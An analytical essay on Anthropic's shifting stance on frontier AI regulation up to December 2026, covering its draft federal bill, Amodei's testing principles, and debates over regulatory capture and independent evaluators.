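In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay released with the framework, Amodei argued that rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed their target. Anthropic already thought that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons or act dangerously by itself, but it did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. It eventually concluded that transparency was the right approach for the time, because disclosure would supply the evidence for better laws later. By June 2026, Amodei wrote, the risks were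 "clearly here". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how seriously frontier models could threaten cybersecurity.

Amodei now wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. He wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any frontier model that did not meet high safety standards. His position was firmer than the framework published at the same time, in which blocking was one of several options and policymakers could start with something lighter. He also allowed for regulatory markets, the idea from the 2024 footnote, in which the government would authorise and inspect private testers.

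The explanation fits the SB 1047 letters well. Anthropic said then that it feared premature rules and estimated that prescriptive ones would make sense in two to three years. The essay appeared 22 months later, so the estimate was only slightly too long. But the explanation fits poorly with two earlier documents, which the essay does not mention. In June 2023, when the risks were even less definite, Anthropic asked for mandatory red teaming and a halt for models that failed. In March 2024 it argued that outsiders had little reason to trust a company's assessment of itself, which is a reason to want more than disclosure.

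Amodei also gave a more political reason, writing that measures such as transparency laws "felt like all that was possible". Anthropic's record suggests that it supported weak laws partly because it thought stronger ones would be a mistake and partly because it thought they could not pass. Better tests can explain only a little of the change, because Anthropic admitted in the framework that a mature system of independent evaluation still did not exist. It had become more willing to support legislation while tests were immature because it thought the danger had grown.

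### A leaked bill and the November outline

In October, Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) brought wider attention to a draft Anthropic had been showing members of Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page text, last edited on 29 September. Outside evaluators would examine the most powerful models every 180 days, and a federal court in Washington could suspend a dangerous one for an initial 45 days. The text never names Anthropic, but a company spokesperson said it represented the June framework, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

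The draft turned the framework's options into a narrow power. A court could block a model only if the model threatened at least $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to about 50 or more people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would have to persuade a judge to block the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.

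Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer and users. The draft had no licensing or standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. It would also have overridden the state laws that Anthropic had supported, and stopped states from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is under existing law. The draft is difficult to reconcile with Anthropic's own condition that only a very strong federal regime should displace state law.

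Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the use of courts, saying the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. But he agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He said Anthropic would revise the language on state law so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and answers that some AI accidents could be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. That is the better rule for an emergency, provided a court reviews the order quickly.

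Six weeks later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for federal legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the one on testing, which calls for "rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license". The tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other key national security risks. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its commercial release, its training or its use inside the company. Amodei wanted a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

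This is the strongest position Anthropic has taken on the question. Testers would need a licence, which the October draft did not require. The use of an administrative process suggests that an agency could decide without first persuading a judge, though Amodei did not say so. The power over internal training would also cover dangers that arise before release, which the 2024 post neglected. However, the principles are an outline. Amodei did not define an unacceptable risk, and Anthropic's last known draft legislation was much weaker.

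### Where matters stood in December 2026

The nearest deadline for outside audits in the United States is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments made in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are expected a month later, by 31 January 2027.

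In Congress, the main rival to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Both proposals would require third-party evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk, and both would override state laws on frontier AI. According to Hashim, the FRONTIER Act includes standards or licensing for the evaluators, while Anthropic's draft does not. The act had not become law by early December.

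Democrats take control of both houses in January, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has said AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation Congress passes, and doubts that enough Republicans would vote to override the veto. In the European Union, companies that sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models. The code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for cases where no qualified evaluator can be found.

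## Would the companies that shape the rules benefit from them?

Anthropic has drafted rules for an industry in which it is one of the largest firms, so critics suspect it of seeking regulatory capture. Anthropic raised this danger itself in March 2024, conceding that a sufficiently rich and motivated actor can capture any form of policy and citing "a well-capitalized AI company" as an example. It saw independent testing capacity as a protection but was warier of industry-led consortia. These might favour approaches that are expensive for every company regardless of size, which would help those with the most to spend on compliance.

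Anthropic belongs to such a consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, which it founded with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023. The Forum has since published guidance on third-party assessment. Little in the guidance would burden a small company, because almost all of it is optional. The Forum describes what its members do without prescribing standards, and lets developers choose when to bring in outsiders and how closely those outsiders look. It allows a company's own staff to carry out one kind of assessment if they are independent enough of the team they are checking. The Forum postponed the question of how to fund assessors. If legislators adopted this guidance as their standard, they would probably ask too little of every company.

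Experts on AI policy also worried about regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. In January and February 2024, just before Anthropic's post, they held 17 interviews with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Most interviewees feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using the rules against competitors. Most did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small and not random, so the counts give some indication of what informed people worried about in early 2024 but don't measure how often capture happens.

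### Costs that keep out rivals

The best-known accusation against Anthropic is regulatory capture, which few of those experts raised. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quotes him as saying the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei also rejected the charge, Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

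Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks repeated the charge on a podcast in August 2026. He gave Amodei's November plan the same label, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

His complaint about start-ups follows the oldest theory of capture, in which established firms welcome strict rules because newcomers can't afford to follow them. In a hypothetical case where testing costs every developer $5 million a year, that cost would be 50% of revenue for a company earning $10 million, 1% for one earning $500 million, and 0.01% for one earning $50 billion.

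Anthropic's reply is to exempt small firms. Under the size thresholds in its June 2026 framework, the $10 million company would normally pay nothing. The rules would cover it only if it spent over $1 billion on research, and testing would then add less than 0.5% to that spending. For the framework, this answers most of Sacks's complaint. California's SB 53 also weakens his complaint about the states, because it puts its main reporting duties on large developers.

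The exemption helps mid-sized companies less. A firm just above the $500 million revenue threshold would give up about 1 per cent of its revenue, roughly a hundred times the share given up by the firm earning $50 billion. That is bearable, but delay could hurt more than fees. If a regulator holds up a model, a company with several others on sale can wait more easily than a company with only one.

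Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply, because the frontier keeps moving. This is a strong objection to using computation alone. Anthropic would address much of it with financial tests, adjusted for inflation, and a yearly review of the criteria.

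Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that AI companies had much use for regulatory barriers. One said such barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs billions of dollars. The other thought AI developers were not yet seeking protection because they had not successfully commercialised their products. The second reason no longer applies to Anthropic, which now has a very large business to protect.

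A regulator may also have its own reasons to prefer a few large companies. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine whether the system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for medicines would suit frontier AI. In that system, which they call approval regulation, a company must test its product and the regulator can then veto its release. They suggest that approval regulation may work best in an oligopoly, because officials can keep track of a few firms and large firms can more easily meet heavy reporting requirements. Officials could therefore become comfortable with a concentrated industry even if nobody lobbied for one.

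Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir and an investor in Anthropic, warned in September that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI were promoting could create an oligopoly. His warning is somewhat more credible because, as a shareholder, he would stand to gain from an oligopoly.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wants product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline AI companies. Liability has no fixed yearly cost, which makes it easier on small firms, but like the deterrence Anthropic proposed for SB 1047, it is weak against the largest catastrophes. The framework would keep liability and add testing. Keeping liability matters for the charge of capture, because a company that could easily pass the tests would benefit greatly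 if passing gave it immunity from lawsuits. Ball's scheme is more generous to developers, since it would protect those that volunteered for certification by a private body from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

### The effect on open models

A size threshold exempts small developers of open models but does little for large ones, whose main difficulty is technical. Ball notes that these developers often can't monitor how people use their models, and their safeguards are easy to remove. The 2024 post did not specify whether to test a model alone or together with its maker's safeguards. Under the framework, the model would be tested as deployed, with its safeguards active, which favours closed models. An agency could also order a developer to restrict a model already in use, but developers can't restrict copies that people have downloaded.

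Critics think this is deliberate. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump* describes Anthropic's policy as relying on controls that the company believes only responsible developers like itself can apply safely. Anthropic had admitted in 2024 that it was not impartial about open models. But if an open model would help someone make a biological weapon, restricting it serves the public, and Anthropic's gain is incidental. The strength of the criticism depends on how great the danger is, which is a good reason for a body without a commercial stake to measure it.

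Another part of the framework would help large developers more directly by giving them channels to report distillation attacks to the government and to each other. In such an attack, someone trains a model on a better model's outputs without permission. Stopping this could keep dangerous abilities from spreading without safeguards, but it would also protect Anthropic from cheaper imitations.

### Rules modelled on Anthropic's own practice

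A company can gain from regulation without excluding anyone if the law requires what the company already does. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. Other interviewees worried that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) were setting the agenda for regulation. A month or two after the interviews, Anthropic offered the RSP as a prototype of a testing regime.

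Dave Karpf, who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, made the same charge against Amodei in September 2026. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei calls only for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, and that he wants the government to impose the testing and auditing Anthropic has already adopted. Karpf is largely right on the facts, because Anthropic already does most of what the framework would require of its competitors.

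But a company that adopted these practices because it believed in them would also want others to follow. Wei and colleagues note that self-regulation can be beneficial and that this kind of agenda-setting is not always harmful. Anthropic would also let each developer write its own safety framework, so a rival could choose different methods.

The more serious danger is that the law would require only what Anthropic is comfortable with. Exempting small firms and allowing court review would not address this. It would take a public body that could raise the standard over the company's objections. Anthropic proposed a yearly review of which developers the rules should cover, but mentioned a broader role for the agency's rulemaking only as a possibility.

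### Evaluators who depend on developers

Karpf favours regulation but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He thinks embedded evaluators amount to self-regulation unless a government backs them. Noah (2026) takes a similar position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*. Noah criticises Trump for saying no regulation is needed, but also refuses to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

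Karpf points out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent for embedded evaluators, are in the banks only because the government requires it. He then asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earn similar salaries from people heavily invested in Anthropic would hardly be independent, and that those who earn a fifth as much for the same work at the next desk would eventually apply to Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in scandal. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is understaffed and not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

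The comparison with Arthur Andersen is too harsh on METR, which has published criticisms of Anthropic while relying on it for access. But METR took no payment for its autumn study, so its conduct is little evidence of how an evaluator would behave if it also got much of its income from Anthropic. Anthropic is paying Accenture to act as an evaluator. Karpf is right that goodwill is a poor basis for oversight. A law similar to the framework would at least stop a developer from dismissing its evaluators and carrying on without any.

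Anthropic also warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding and most generous evaluator. Its framework would require evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer and to certify their independence, but most of the stronger safeguards are only suggestions.

Pooled funding is probably the most useful of them. Developers would pay into a common fund, so an evaluator that criticised one company would not lose its fee. The fund could also reduce the burden on smaller firms. In the invented example, the companies earning $500 million and $50 billion would together pay $10 million for testing. If they split this in proportion to revenue, the smaller would pay about $99,000 and the larger about $9.9 million. However, if companies could cut their contributions at will, evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole, so the law should set the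 contributions. Government funding, which Anthropic also suggested, would avoid that dependence but expose evaluators to budget cuts.

Random assignment is the most direct way to prevent developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggested that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and that highly rated evaluators could then be randomly assigned to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. This requires enough good evaluators. If only two organisations can competently assess biological risks, a developer knows it will get one of them, and both will want to stay on good terms with the developer.

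Licensing would exclude incompetent evaluators and let a regulator revoke the licences of dishonest ones. It would not make evaluators independent of their customers, and it could exclude small research groups if the standards favoured large consulting firms. Anthropic has also wavered on licensing, which it left out of the leaked draft bill.

To limit the revolving door, Anthropic suggested cooling-off periods during which evaluators could not take jobs with developers. This addresses Karpf's objection about job applications, but it makes the salary problem worse, because someone who must give up a lucrative career move will want more pay as an evaluator or will not take the job.

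### What officials know and worry about

None of these safeguards limits a company's influence over the officials who write the rules. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed considered this the most important channel. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they named agenda-setting, which means steering policymakers towards some problems and solutions and away from others. In 13, they named direct advocacy. Industry employed 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite.

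Officials also depend on companies for information. When a drug company runs a trial, the FDA sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the company does. Carpenter and Ezell describe several ways in which an AI regulator could know less. It might see a developer's models but only some of its tests, or approve a model and never see a modified version. It might see every test and still miss a danger because the tests were poor. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and no comparable workforce exists for frontier AI. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to complete follow-up studies after it approves a drug. One study of drugs approved in 2008 found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do such studies.

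Anthropic's 2024 requests for public spending on NIST and academic computing are good evidence against this part of the charge, since a company that wanted officials to remain ignorant would be unlikely to make them. Wei and colleagues recommend much the same, arguing that full funding for NIST could make the government less reliant on industry expertise.

Anthropic has nonetheless done much to set the agenda. It chose which risks its framework would cover, then supplied draft legislation. Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said policymakers had wanted to know what its ideas would look like as law. Mowshowitz objects that even a draft meant for negotiation serves as a template or anchor for what follows. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this one was a poor template because the bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than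 passing nothing.

This influence has limits. By October, Washington was losing patience with the leaders of AI companies and had begun to see them as a political liability, according to Curi (2026) in *Washington's message to AI execs*. The companies still kept trying to shape the rules. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. Their agreement makes it less likely that the rules would favour Anthropic over its largest rivals, but the rules could still favour all three over everyone else.

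### Telling capture from sincere advocacy

Much of the argument is about whether Anthropic is sincere, which matters less than either side suggests. Under the definition Wei and colleagues use, regulatory capture requires a bad law, whatever the company's motives. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he writes but still doesn't want him to design the rules. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of companies that complain of capture when doing so serves their own interests. The same caution applies to accusers such as Sacks, a venture capitalist, though having interests doesn't make him wrong.

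Anthropic's position on provisions that would protect the public at its own expense is better evidence. If the company mainly wanted an advantage, it would resist random assignment, a fund it could not control and standards above its current practice. The exemption for small firms and the refusal of legal immunity are hard to explain as an attempt to shut out start-ups. The leaked draft is more troubling, because in private Anthropic offered Congress weaker terms on evaluators and state law than it had recommended in public. That fits the fear of weak regulation better than Sacks's theory. Cimino's explanation is that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. Whether Anthropic presses for licensing and independent funding in the next bill will test that explanation.

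Once a law is in force, a regulator could look for capture directly. It could check whether companies stop growing just below the threshold, whether developers rehire evaluators who have criticised them, and how many evaluators later work for companies they reviewed. It could also assign evaluators at random for some reviews and let developers choose their own for the rest. If the assigned evaluators found many more problems in comparable models, developers would evidently be choosing lenient evaluators.
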